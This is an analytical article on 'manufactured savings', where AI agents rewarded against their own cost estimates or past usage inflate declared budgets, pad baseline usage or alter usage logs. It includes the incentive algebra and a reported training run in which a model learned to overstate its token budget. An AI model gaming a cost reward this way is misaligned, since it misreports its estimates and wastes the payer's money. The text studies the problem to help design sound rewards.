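# Manufactured savings when AI agents are rewarded against their own cost estimates or past usage

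## Rewards that compare an agent's spending with a reference

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a terminal or a web search. Providers usually charge for it by the token, the unit of text that the model reads and writes. A developer who wants a cheaper agent can reward it for spending less than a reference figure, such as the agent's own cost estimate, the budget it planned, or its usage last month.

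If the agent can raise the reference figure, it can earn the reward without doing the same work at a lower cost. A saving rewarded this way is a manufactured saving.

### Why developers put cost into the reward

Agents cost much more to run than chatbots. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software repair tasks, four times each. An agentic coding task used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code. Most were input tokens, because the agent resends its whole history every round. The provider therefore bills for a file again in every round after the agent opens it, though at a discount.

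The bill is also hard to predict, and users pay even when a run fails. On the same problem, the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as much. Accuracy was highest at intermediate cost. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files again.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's internal budget, mainly the tokens its reasoning uses, from its external budget, which covers the money, time and inventory its actions commit. In the paper's warehouse simulation, the agent uses up dollars, weeks and storage space at the same time. A developer could set a reference in any of these units.

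Some of the expense is a by-product of training. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers, with no limit on the reasoning before them. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not favor length, and the finished DeepSeek-R1 model still overthinks simple questions. Rewarding correctness alone does not discourage unnecessary spending, which is why there is interest in rewards that include cost.

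Companies that buy AI services have started to ration them. Bloomberg's *Companies Push Employees to Use AI — Just Not Too Much* describes a cap at Uber of 1,500 dollars per employee per month for certain coding tools. Uber had already spent its annual budget for one of them. These caps apply to human employees, and no agent is rewarded for staying under them, but a company with such a budget already has a reference figure that an agent's spending could be compared with.

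### How a reward becomes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A complete attempt is called an episode, and the program adds up the rewards when it ends. Episodes can be long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that a single mathematical answer can take from 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, and cites one software set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

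An agent usually receives one score, at the end of a task, but training has to adjust the probability of every token the model wrote. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) treats this mismatch as the central difficulty in training agents. Credit assignment is the rule that determines which of the model's outputs a reward strengthens.

A widely used method is group-relative training, or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model answers the same question several times. Training then strengthens the answers that scored above the group's average and weakens those that scored below it. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) writes the adjustment for answer $i$, known as its advantage, as

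$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer scores the same, no answer stands out and the group provides no useful signal, a weakness that *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

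Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, which is a crude way to assign credit. Zhang notes that one wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Likewise, if an answer opens with a number that happened to raise its score, training makes that number more likely, along with everything after it.

Researchers often call the group's average a "baseline", but they also use that word for the reference, the figure that a cost reward compares spending with. The reference determines how large the reward is, and the group's average then determines how that reward affects training.

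### What counts as a saving

Write $R$ for the reference and $C$ for the actual cost. The credited saving, as a share of the reference, is

$$S = \frac{R - C}{R}$$

Suppose a task needs 1,000 tokens. The agent declares that it will need 2,000, uses 1,000, and receives credit for a 50% saving. If it had declared 1,000, it would have done the same work at the same cost and received no credit.

When that reward is used in group-relative training, four sampled answers to one question might all be correct and use 1,000 tokens each. They would differ only in the budget that the model happened to write down first.

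| Declared budget | Tokens spent | Credited saving | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | −0.96 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | −0.96 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 33% | +0.58 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | +1.35 |

Training on this group makes the accurate declarations less likely and the inflated ones more likely. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone or understanding how the reward works, because training can select from random variation in the declared numbers. The example is invented, but *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run in which a model did inflate its own token budget.

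Real cases will often be mixed, with some true saving and some inflation. Let $H$ be what the same work would have cost without the reward. Then

$$R - C = (R - H) + (H - C)$$

The term $H - C$ is the real saving. The term $R - H$ is the gap between the reference and what the agent would really have spent on the work, and it is the manufactured part of the saving when the agent created that gap by raising the reference. For example, an agent that declares 2,000 tokens for a 1,000-token task and uses 800 gets credit for a 60% saving, three times the real saving of 20%.

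Nobody observes $H$ directly, because the rewarded agent never does the work without the reward at the same time. Instead, one can make a held-out estimate of $H$, using runs or data that the rewarded agent doesn't control.

### Three ways to raise a reference

An agent can state a higher number, as in the example. Writing 2,000 takes no more effort than writing 1,000. Stating a higher number works only where somebody uses the agent's statement as the reference.

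An agent can also raise the reference by actually using more tokens while it is being set. Suppose a firm uses this month's usage as next month's reference. An agent that needs 1,000 tokens per task uses 2,000 this month by rereading files and running tests twice, then returns to 1,000 and is rewarded for a 50% saving. Every record is accurate, but for each pair of tasks, one in each month, the firm has paid for 3,000 tokens when 2,000 would have been enough, and it also pays the reward.

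People have already wasted AI tokens to rank higher on usage leaderboards. IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026), relying on the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an internal ranking of Meta's heaviest AI users, some of whom reportedly left agents running for hours just to consume tokens. According to Bloomberg, Amazon shut down a similar leaderboard because it encouraged needless tasks. Neither account mentions a later reward for using less, but if either company had used that period as its reference, stopping the needless usage would have looked like a saving.

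Finally, an agent can alter the record: the usage log, the file that holds last month's total, or the script that computes the total from the log. This requires no false estimate or wasted tokens, but it does require write access, so preventing it is partly a matter of ordinary computer security. Locking the record stops this method but doesn't stop an agent from raising the reference by actually wasting tokens.

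### Honest error and worse work

Even a good forecaster will sometimes guess high when costs double from one run to the next, so a single run that comes in under its estimate is weak evidence that the agent inflated the estimate. Inflation appears when the reward depends on the estimate, while honest error would occur anyway, so it is more useful to compare the same agent's estimates with and without that reward.

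Current models mostly underestimate what they will use. Bai and colleagues asked eight models to predict their token use before starting a task. All eight underestimated it, and their predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most. Lin and colleagues tested five models in four environments, and in all twenty combinations the model underestimated its remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. If an agent starts to overestimate consistently after training on a relative cost reward, there is therefore reason to suspect that it is inflating its estimates, though a penalty for overruns could also have taught it to leave a sensible safety margin.

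An agent can also spend less by doing worse work. This is a separate problem, because the reference can be sound and the savings real. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in quality in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* by imposing token caps on coding agents that repaired small programs. In the main comparison, a cap cut average use by about 94%, from 10,088 tokens per run to 630. The share of programs repaired, which token counts don't measure, fell from 73.5% to 53.5%.

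In the same experiment, a quarter of the uncapped runs continued until they hit a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, which works out to most of the average usage. Average past usage can therefore greatly exceed what a typical task needs, even when no agent has gamed anything. The tasks were small and the model was a compressed open one running on ordinary processors, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger agents. The accounting problem does carry over, because a drop in usage is a meaningful saving only when the work stays the same.

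### Who sets the reference, and when

References differ in who sets them, at what point, and whether the agent can move them.

| Reference | Who sets it | When | How the agent could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared budget | The agent | Just before the work | By stating a higher number |
| Prior-usage reference | The developer or payer, from the agent's earlier costs | After earlier runs, before the rewarded one | By spending more earlier, or by altering the log |
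| Peer benchmark | The developer or payer, from what others spent on comparable work | Before, during or after the work | Through its peers, by collusion or shared training |
| Frozen model | The developer, by running a copy that training no longer changes | Usually before training | By altering the stored results |
| Fixed limit | The developer, the payer or a physical constraint | Before the work | By influencing the data or the people behind the limit |

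A frozen model or a fixed limit counts as an external reference as long as the agent cannot influence it, which has to be checked in each case. Nabi and colleagues set their caps by running agents on a separate batch of tasks. They took the 75th percentile of the cost of a first attempt, with some adjustments, and multiplied it by one, two or four. They froze the caps before the main experiment, and no reward depended on them, so the agents had no incentive to inflate their usage. If the agents had run the first batch knowing they would be rewarded for finishing far below the cap, the same procedure would have produced a prior-usage reference.

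An external reference can also be too loose. Gurman, in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending*, reports that Apple cut the daily allowance of some engineers from 300 dollars to 200. Some employees said that few people had been using the full 300, and the actual savings remain unclear. If people were paid for every dollar they spent below a limit like that, most of them would earn money for carrying on as before, even though no one had raised the limit.

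A reference based on past usage also creates the opposite problem, known as the ratchet effect. Saving today lowers tomorrow's reference, which weakens the incentive to save. Peer benchmarks depend heavily on who the peers are. An agent might find it hard to influence independent peers, but several samples from one model all shift together when training changes that model.

An agent that can raise its reference may still not learn to do so. When the agent declares its own budget, the declaration and the reward for beating it fall within one episode, so group-relative training reinforces the declaration directly. When the reference is prior usage, the agent may waste resources in one episode and receive the reward in another. Ordinary group-relative training adds up rewards only within an episode, so it does not credit the earlier waste. To learn padding, the agent would then need something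 else, such as training that joins several attempts into one episode, or enough capability to work out the scheme from its instructions. Determining which of these references an agent learns to inflate, and under what training conditions, therefore requires evidence from training in addition to the arithmetic of savings.

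## When inflation pays: the incentive analysis

Whether an agent gains by raising its reference depends on what it gives up now and how much more reward it gets later. A few lines of algebra give both amounts for each kind of reference. From here on, $B$ stands for the reference, because reinforcement learning uses $R$ for rewards. $C$ is still the actual cost.

### A budget the agent declares

Suppose an agent declares $B$ before it starts work, and its reward is $B - C$. Adding one unit to $B$ adds one unit to the reward and leaves $C$ unchanged. No declaration is best, because a larger one always gives a larger reward.

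The relative saving, $S = 1 - C/B$, can never exceed 100%, so inflating the declaration brings diminishing returns. On a 1,000-token task, raising the declaration from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds 50 percentage points of credited saving, while raising it from 10,000 to 20,000 adds only five. These diminishing returns might limit inflation.

Group-relative training largely removes that brake, because it scales the rewards by their spread within the group. Four correct answers that use 1,000 tokens each and declare 10,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 get advantages of −0.96, −0.96, +0.58 and +1.35, the same as when every declaration was ten times smaller. In a real run, some answers would also be wrong, and differences in correctness would far outweigh these small differences in saving. On questions that the model always gets right, the incentive to declare more tokens stays at full strength until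 the differences in saving shrink to about the size of the constant $\epsilon$.

A cap limits how much an agent can inflate its declarations but does not make them honest. If the developer accepts declarations up to 5,000 tokens, the agent does best by declaring 5,000 for every task, whether the task needs 1,000 or 4,000, so the declaration carries no information about the task.

A flat charge on the declaration doesn't work either. With a charge of $k$ per declared unit, the reward becomes

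$$B - C - kB = (1-k)B - C$$

The agent still gains by inflating its declaration if $k$ is below 1, and does best to declare zero if $k$ is above 1. When $k$ is exactly 1, the declaration has no effect on the reward, which reduces to a penalty on actual cost.

The developer could instead penalise the gap between declared and actual token use by subtracting $k|B - C|$, with $k$ greater than 1. The agent then does best when $B = C$. But every matching pair earns zero, so an agent that declares and uses 2,000 tokens does as well as one that declares and uses 1,000. The developer still needs a separate penalty for token use. Some reward rules do make a truthful estimate the agent's best choice, but they need more careful design than a cap or a single penalty.

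Companies have the same problem with employees. Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that when pay depends on performance against a budget, both superiors and subordinates lie while drawing it up. The company then loses the unbiased information it needs to coordinate its departments. A developer who uses an agent's estimates to schedule work or set prices would lose similar information, in addition to rewarding false savings.

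### A reference taken from past spending

With a prior-usage reference, a higher figure costs real tokens. Let this period's reference be last period's cost, $B_t = C_{t-1}$, and let overspending count against the agent as much as saving counts for it. The reward in period $t$ is

$$r_t = C_{t-1} - C_t$$

Let $d$ be the discount factor, the value now of one unit of reward that arrives a period later. An agent that wastes one unit loses 1 now and gains 1 next period, because the reference is then higher. The net result is $d - 1$, a loss whenever $d$ is below 1.

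Now suppose the developer rewards savings but ignores overuse, perhaps because penalties seem harsh. An agent that needs 100 units per period can alternate between using 200 and 100. It earns nothing in the high-use periods and 100 in each low-use one. Its average use is 150, which is 50% more than if it had used a steady 100 and earned nothing. Nothing in the scheme limits the size of the swing, so alternating between 1,000 and 100 would earn 900 every second period.

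A partial penalty doesn't necessarily stop this. If each unit of overspending reduces the agent's reward by a fraction $p$ of what a unit of saving adds, the agent still gains from waste whenever $p$ is smaller than $d$. The table shows the value of one wasted unit under several rules, assuming the agent's spending had been steady and $d = 0.9$.

| Rule for the reference | Cost to the agent now | Later reward | Net |
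|---|---|---|---|
| Last period's cost, full penalty for overspending | 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Average of the last four periods, full penalty | 1 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| Last period's cost, half penalty | 0.5 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| Last period's cost, no penalty | 0 | 0.90 | +0.90 |
| One unrewarded baseline period, used for the next four | 0 | 3.10 | +3.10 |

The last row describes a common savings scheme, in which the developer measures usage for a while and then rewards improvement on it. One wasted unit raises the reference in four rewarded periods, so it returns $d + d^2 + d^3 + d^4$, or about 3.1, to the agent. If the developer pays a dollar for every credited dollar of saving, each dollar wasted in the baseline period eventually costs the developer five dollars, one for the waste and four in rewards. Even if the developer charges the agent 1 per unit of baseline spending, the agent still gains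 from waste once two later periods use the same baseline and $d$ is above about 0.62.

Paying only for savings also rewards random variation. Imagine an honest agent whose cost each period is 100 or 200 with equal probability, and which is paid whatever it saves relative to the previous period. A quarter of the time, a cost of 200 is followed by a cost of 100, so the agent collects an average of 25 per period without becoming more efficient. A rule that also penalises overspending would pay it zero on average. Twofold swings are realistic, since Bai and colleagues found them between runs of the same agent on the same problem.

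### The ratchet effect

The same algebra applies to an agent that finds a way to save. Under the symmetric rule, an agent that saves one unit in one period earns 1 now and loses $d$ next period because its reference is lower. It keeps $1 - d$, or 0.1 when $d$ is 0.9. Under a fixed reference it would keep the whole unit. If the saving is permanent, the agent earns 1 once, whereas under a fixed reference it would earn 1 in every period, worth 10 in total at this discount factor.

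Adding up the discounted rewards over all periods gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d^{\,t-1}(C_{t-1} - C_t) = C_0 - (1-d)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d^{\,t-1} C_t$$

Here $C_0$ is the cost in the period before the scheme began. Apart from that starting figure, the agent faces an ordinary penalty on its spending, scaled down by $1 - d$. The symmetric rule therefore rewards saving, but only weakly. If shorter work might produce a wrong answer, the reward may not be worth the risk. With $d$ at 0.9, saving a unit benefits the agent only if doing so lowers its expected reward for correctness by less than 0.1. The weak incentive also gives the agent less reason to cut corners, but a developer could get that benefit more simply by giving cost a small weight against a fixed reference.

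Economists met this problem in planned economies. Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that a Soviet factory that met or exceeded its plan got a higher target for later years, which weakened its manager's incentive to make an effort in the current year. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) modelled a factory that chooses its output over many periods by weighing a higher reward today against more ambitious targets later. The rule for updating the target is a given in his model, much as it is in the formula above.

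In practice, a planner usually looks at the results before deciding what to demand next. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a planner who cannot commit to a rule for revising the payment scheme. A 1983 version of the paper models this as a two-period game. The firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, while the planner can only assign a probability to each. The planner offers a scheme, observes what the firm produces, updates the probabilities and offers a new scheme.

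A highly productive firm earns more when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, because the planner then sets more generous terms. So the firm has a reason to hide its productivity by producing less at first. The planner can sometimes get the firm to reveal its productivity, but may have to use a first-period scheme that would be a poor choice if there were no second period. Freixas and colleagues expect such a scheme to pay more for each extra unit of output than a single-period scheme would.

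A developer who watches an agent's usage and then revises its budget is in the planner's position. Promising to leave the reference alone would fix the incentive, but the promise is hard to keep once the agent has shown that it can do the work for half the budget. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied a closer case, in which the employer may observe cost directly. They found that no first-period scheme fully separates agents of different ability. Some perform alike, so the employer can't tell which of them could have done the work for less.

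The evidence from people is mixed. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Charness, Kuhn and Villeval observed substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory experiment, but these nearly disappeared when firms or workers had to compete in a labour market. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues proved that managers who earn a bonus for reaching a target, and more for exceeding it, hold back only under certain conditions.

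*The Ratchet Effect*, an analysis of nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, rejects the hypothesis for the managers it covers. Their targets rose after good results, but the managers found the new targets easier to reach, more so where long-term commitments were more credible. A rising target is therefore weak evidence of a damaged incentive if the work has also become easier. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a budget that shrinks more slowly than the real cost of the work, which might fall because the developer has installed a cheaper search tool.

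### Round trips that earn a reward

If an agent goes from 100 units to 200 and back, the symmetric rule gives it a net reward of zero, before discounting, while the savings-only rule gives it 100. Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the same difference when they gave robots and simulated vehicles extra rewards for making progress.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Learning is slow when the only reward is at the goal, so in their first experiments they also rewarded riding towards it, but did not penalise riding away. The program learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward each time the circle brought it closer to the goal.

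Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrates the problem with an agent moving along a short row of positions. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Without discounting, an agent that steps back and forth forever earns more than one that goes to the goal.

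Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when an extra reward is safe. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays for a move from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$F(s, s') = d\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent earns a reward for moving to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back. In Klassen's example the potentials rise in steps of 3, so going back now carries a penalty of 4, and the shuttle loses 2 per round trip.

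The proof uses $Q(s,a)$, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. Adding $F$ changes this to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The amount subtracted is the same for every action available in the state, so whichever action was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task. Their result also allows rescaling the original reward by a positive constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

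The prior-usage rule fits this form almost exactly. Count last period's cost as part of the state, and let the potential be minus that cost, $\Phi(s_t) = -C_{t-1}$. Then $F$ equals $C_{t-1} - dC_t$, and the symmetric reward splits into two parts:

$$C_{t-1} - C_t = (C_{t-1} - dC_t) - (1-d)\,C_t$$

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping, so it can't change which behaviour is best. The remaining term is a penalty of $1 - d$ on every unit spent, the same weak incentive that the ratchet calculation gave. Without discounting, this penalty is zero, and over an endless series of periods the scheme gives no reason to save or to waste.

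Shaping may still affect how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, a potential-based reward has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of $Q$. A savings-only reward has no such guarantee because, like the bicycle's progress reward, it leaves out the negative rewards.

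### What training can learn

All of this assumes an agent that counts next period's reward. Training often gives it no way to do so.

In policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, the model samples an output $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The expected direction of the update is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

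Suppose the reward is $B - C$ and nothing in $y$ can change $B$. The reference then contributes

$$B\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = B\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = B\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because probabilities always add up to 1. A high reference makes every output look good and a low one makes every output look bad, and on average neither favours any output over the others. *BOW* (2025), which is about training models to reason before they predict the next word, uses the same fact to explain a failure: if the reward is the same whatever reasoning the model writes, training has no expected effect on the reasoning.

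The reference $B$ drops out completely only when the reward is a plain difference, $B - C$. If the reward is the share saved, $1 - C/B$, a larger $B$ makes each token count for less relative to correctness. If only savings count, spending beyond $B$ doesn't change the reward. In both cases the reference affects how strongly training discourages spending, but the model still gets no credit for changing the reference.

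A declared budget is different because the declaration is part of the model's output $y$, so training favours larger numbers. By the time the work begins, the declaration is fixed and drops out of the average training update for that work, which then favours using fewer resources. One training run can therefore teach a model both to inflate its estimates and to use fewer resources. SelfBudgeter's reward is of this kind because the model writes its own budget before it answers.

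When the reference is prior usage, the incentive to inflate depends on where the training episode ends. If last month's work took place in earlier episodes, this month's outputs can't change it, so training treats $B$ as a constant and the training signal is the same as a plain penalty on cost, at full strength. An agent planning over many periods with $d = 0.9$ would keep a tenth of each unit saved, while a model trained one episode at a time gets credit for the whole unit and none for padding. Because the same weights produce the model's behaviour in every period, the habit of using less will probably carry over into later baseline periods.

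Developers can unintentionally change this incentive by moving the episode boundary. SCoRe, which rewards a model for improving on its own first attempt, puts both attempts in one episode, whereas HAPO compares new answers with a record built up during training.

### Training across episodes, and tasks that never end

Some researchers deliberately let rewards reach back across episodes, because they want agents to explore first and use what they learned later. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents a method of this kind called LaMer. An agent attempts a task $N$ times in a row, and the method credits an action at step $t$ of episode $n$ with

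$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

The first term is the reward still to come in the current episode. The sum adds the whole reward of each later episode, discounted by $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ per episode. Between episodes, the agent writes a reflection on what happened, and training rewards the reflection according to the result of the next episode.

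LaMer has no cost reference. If a developer added one based on the previous attempt, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ would play exactly the role of $d$, and every line of the table of wasted units would apply. With a savings-only reward, waste in the first attempt would be credited with reward from the second. Training could not distinguish a useful exploratory step from a pointless one if both raised the later reward.

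Memory also matters because it lets an agent tell whether it is on its first attempt or its third. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the agent keeps the full transcript of its earlier episodes in view while the environment resets. An agent with such a record can learn to use many resources in one attempt and few in another. Without cross-episode credit, it could still recognise a baseline period, but training would not reward it for padding its usage there.

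When a task never ends, such as maintaining a company's software for months, there is no boundary, and the reference updates while the agent works. Whether training then credits the padding depends on the discount factor. With a discount of 0.99 per step and 1,000 steps between updates, $d$ is about 0.00004, so a reward that distant hardly counts. At 0.999 per step, $d$ is about 0.37, which is enough to make waste worthwhile if overspending carries little or no penalty. The same reference rule can therefore be harmless or exploitable depending on a setting that a developer may have chosen for other reasons.

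### Selection between training runs

Even when each learner cares only about its immediate reward, something outside it may favour learners that invest in the future. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this. It calls an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the learner's score, and hidden if it is present but the learner behaves as though it were not. In these terms, ordinary within-episode training hides the incentive to pad for a later reference. The paper investigates what reveals such incentives.

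One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. The agents learned with a discount factor of zero, so they should always have defected. They almost always did when there was no outer selection process.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The individual learners were as short-sighted as before, but large populations now often learned to cooperate, especially when selection rounds were close together. Cooperation also appeared with a different outer process that adjusted the agents to maximise their summed reward over several steps, but not when that process counted only one step.

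Population-based training produced cooperation even when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened through a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and so tends to be receiving the benefit. To check this, they ran Q-learning, a simple learning method, without outer selection. The agent came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and the behaviour persisted in longer experiments. However, these runs needed a special starting point, without which the agent always learned to defect.

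They also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions change what its users like and which users stay. Over 20 trials, selection made the recommenders more accurate and their users change faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit the incentive even when it was available.

A corresponding risk arises for cost references when a company runs several versions of an agent, compares each with its own baseline month, and keeps the one with the largest credited saving. A version that spent 200 in the baseline month and 100 afterwards beats one that spent 100 throughout. If whatever made it spend more at the start carries over to the next generation, the company is selecting for padding, even though no training step rewarded it.

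The analogy is imperfect. In the dilemma, an agent that always cooperates does better than one that always defects, but an agent that always overspends earns nothing because its cost is as high as its reference. To profit, it has to behave differently in baseline and rewarded periods, which requires a cue such as a date, a memory file or an instruction. A single round of selection will also often pick a version that was just unlucky in its baseline month, and its successors won't inherit that bad luck. The learners in the dilemma were also tiny, with policies of one adjustable number. Krueger and colleagues chose such simple tests so that a learner would pursue any incentive it could detect. Their failure rates therefore don't indicate how often a language model would learn to pad.

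Their remedy, context swapping, moves learners among several copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits another. In the dilemma, it reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, though as much as 20% remained with ten learners and selection at every step. It did not help in the news simulation, where the copies diverged and the best behaviour in one was no longer the best in another. A company could do the equivalent by judging each version of an agent against a baseline set by a different version, but this would have the same problem if the versions handled different kinds of work.

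### A model that knows the rule

A capable model might not need to learn padding by trial and error. Suppose its instructions mention that this month's usage will set next month's allowance and that the operator will score it on savings. Working out that waste now would raise its score later takes a few lines, and a model that can do competition mathematics can do that too. It could then pad its usage because it predicts the reward, even if the reward comes in a later episode and it has never been rewarded for padding before.

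Besides knowing the rule, the model must be motivated to raise a score that arrives after its current task ends. Training on rewards within an episode doesn't obviously produce that motivation. It might do so indirectly, if a model that has learned to exploit declared budgets generalises to looking for whatever raises its score, but this is conjecture. Krueger and colleagues' agents had no instructions to read, so their results don't settle the question.

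An experimenter could test for padding directly with few resources. They could give the same agent the same tasks in a baseline period, tell it about the coming reward in half of the runs, and compare its token use. Higher token use in the informed runs, without better work, would be evidence of padding. Ordinary training would do little to correct padding, because an unrewarded baseline period doesn't penalise the extra tokens.

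## A training experiment in which a model inflated its own token budget

SelfBudgeter trains a language model to state a token budget before it answers a question. Li and colleagues at Peking University released the method in 2025 because reasoning models use far too many tokens on simple questions. They published a revised version in July 2026 with a co-author from ByteDance. A correct answer earns a higher reward when it comes in under the declared budget, and in one setting the model learned to declare larger budgets.

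The budget is also meant to forecast the wait for users. In one of the paper's illustrations, a budget of 200 tokens means a wait of about ten seconds and 1,800 means a minute and a half, so the user can decide whether to wait. An inflated budget makes that forecast wrong.

### How the training works

Before training, the model answers every training question, and the developers record the length of each answer and whether it was correct. The length of a correct answer caps the budget the model may later declare for that question, since that many tokens were evidently enough. There is no cap if the answer was wrong, because the number of tokens needed is unknown.

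The model then learns the new format by imitating worked examples. In the 2026 version, Li and colleagues used 3,630 of them: 1,500 school word problems from GSM8K, 1,500 competition problems from MATH, and 630 harder problems from s1k. The budget field in every example gives the solution's true token count, so the model at first sees only accurate declarations. Without this supervised start, even long training often taught the model only the format.

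Finally, the model trains with GRPO on about 30,000 mathematics problems, going through them three times and sampling five answers per question. The main model has 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Li and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.

### The reward

An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The score of any other answer is the sum of two parts. In the notation used so far, $B$ is the declared budget and $C$ is the length of the solution. The first part is a penalty for exceeding the cap $B_{\max}$:

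$$P = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } B \le B_{\max} \\ -0.4 & \text{if } B > B_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Here $B_{\max}$ is the length of the untrained model's answer if that answer was correct, and infinity if it was wrong.

The second part compares the solution with the budget. It uses a tolerance $\alpha$, so that with $\alpha = 0.5$ a solution may be up to 50% shorter or longer than its budget. Outside that range, the answer gets a minimum score $s_{\min}$. Inside it, the score is

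$$Q = s_{\min} + (s_{\max} - s_{\min}) \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi\,|C - C^*|}{2\alpha B}\right)$$

where $C^*$ is the length that earns the maximum score $s_{\max}$. All three values depend on whether the answer is correct.

| Answer | $s_{\min}$ | $s_{\max}$ | Best length $C^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 1 | $(1-\alpha)B$ |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 | $(1+\alpha)B$ |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.5$, a correct answer scores best at 500 tokens and a wrong one at 1,500. Li and colleagues wanted correct answers to become concise and the model to reason for longer where it had failed. They also chose the numbers so that any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one. The worst correct answer, outside the range and over the cap, scores 0.1, while the best wrong answer scores 0.

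### Inflation late in training

Li and colleagues tracked the average budget and the average solution length on GSM8K and MATH over about 700 training steps, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5. They report that once the model had learned to match its budget to its solution, it "tends to inflate the predicted budget during later training stages". This puts the solution near the lower end of the permitted range, where a correct answer scores more. They call this reward hacking. They plot both averages but do not state the size of the gap in the text.

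Ordinary estimation error probably doesn't explain the inflation. The model had trained on true token counts and learned to match them before its estimates diverged. Lin and colleagues found that models without such training mostly underestimate their token counts.

Still, the finding rests on one team's interpretation of its own training curves, for one setting of one reward, and no one else seems to have replicated it. The model answered mathematics questions in a single response, without tools, which is much simpler than an agent's work. It would help to see how the declared budgets change in a run that doesn't reward the model for staying under them.

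The 2025 preprint also counted how often solutions matched their budgets, but this measure would not have detected the inflation. A solution counted as a match if its length was within 50% of the budget, so a model that declared exactly twice as many tokens as it used would have matched every time.

### Why a larger budget scores better

Li and colleagues explain the inflation only in words, and the derivation that follows is not theirs. As before, let $S = 1 - C/B$ be the credited saving. Putting the paper's values into the formula gives, for $S$ between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$,

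$$Q_{\text{correct}} = 0.75 + 0.25\,\sin\frac{\pi S}{2\alpha}, \qquad Q_{\text{wrong}} = -0.25 - 0.25\,\sin\frac{\pi S}{2\alpha}$$

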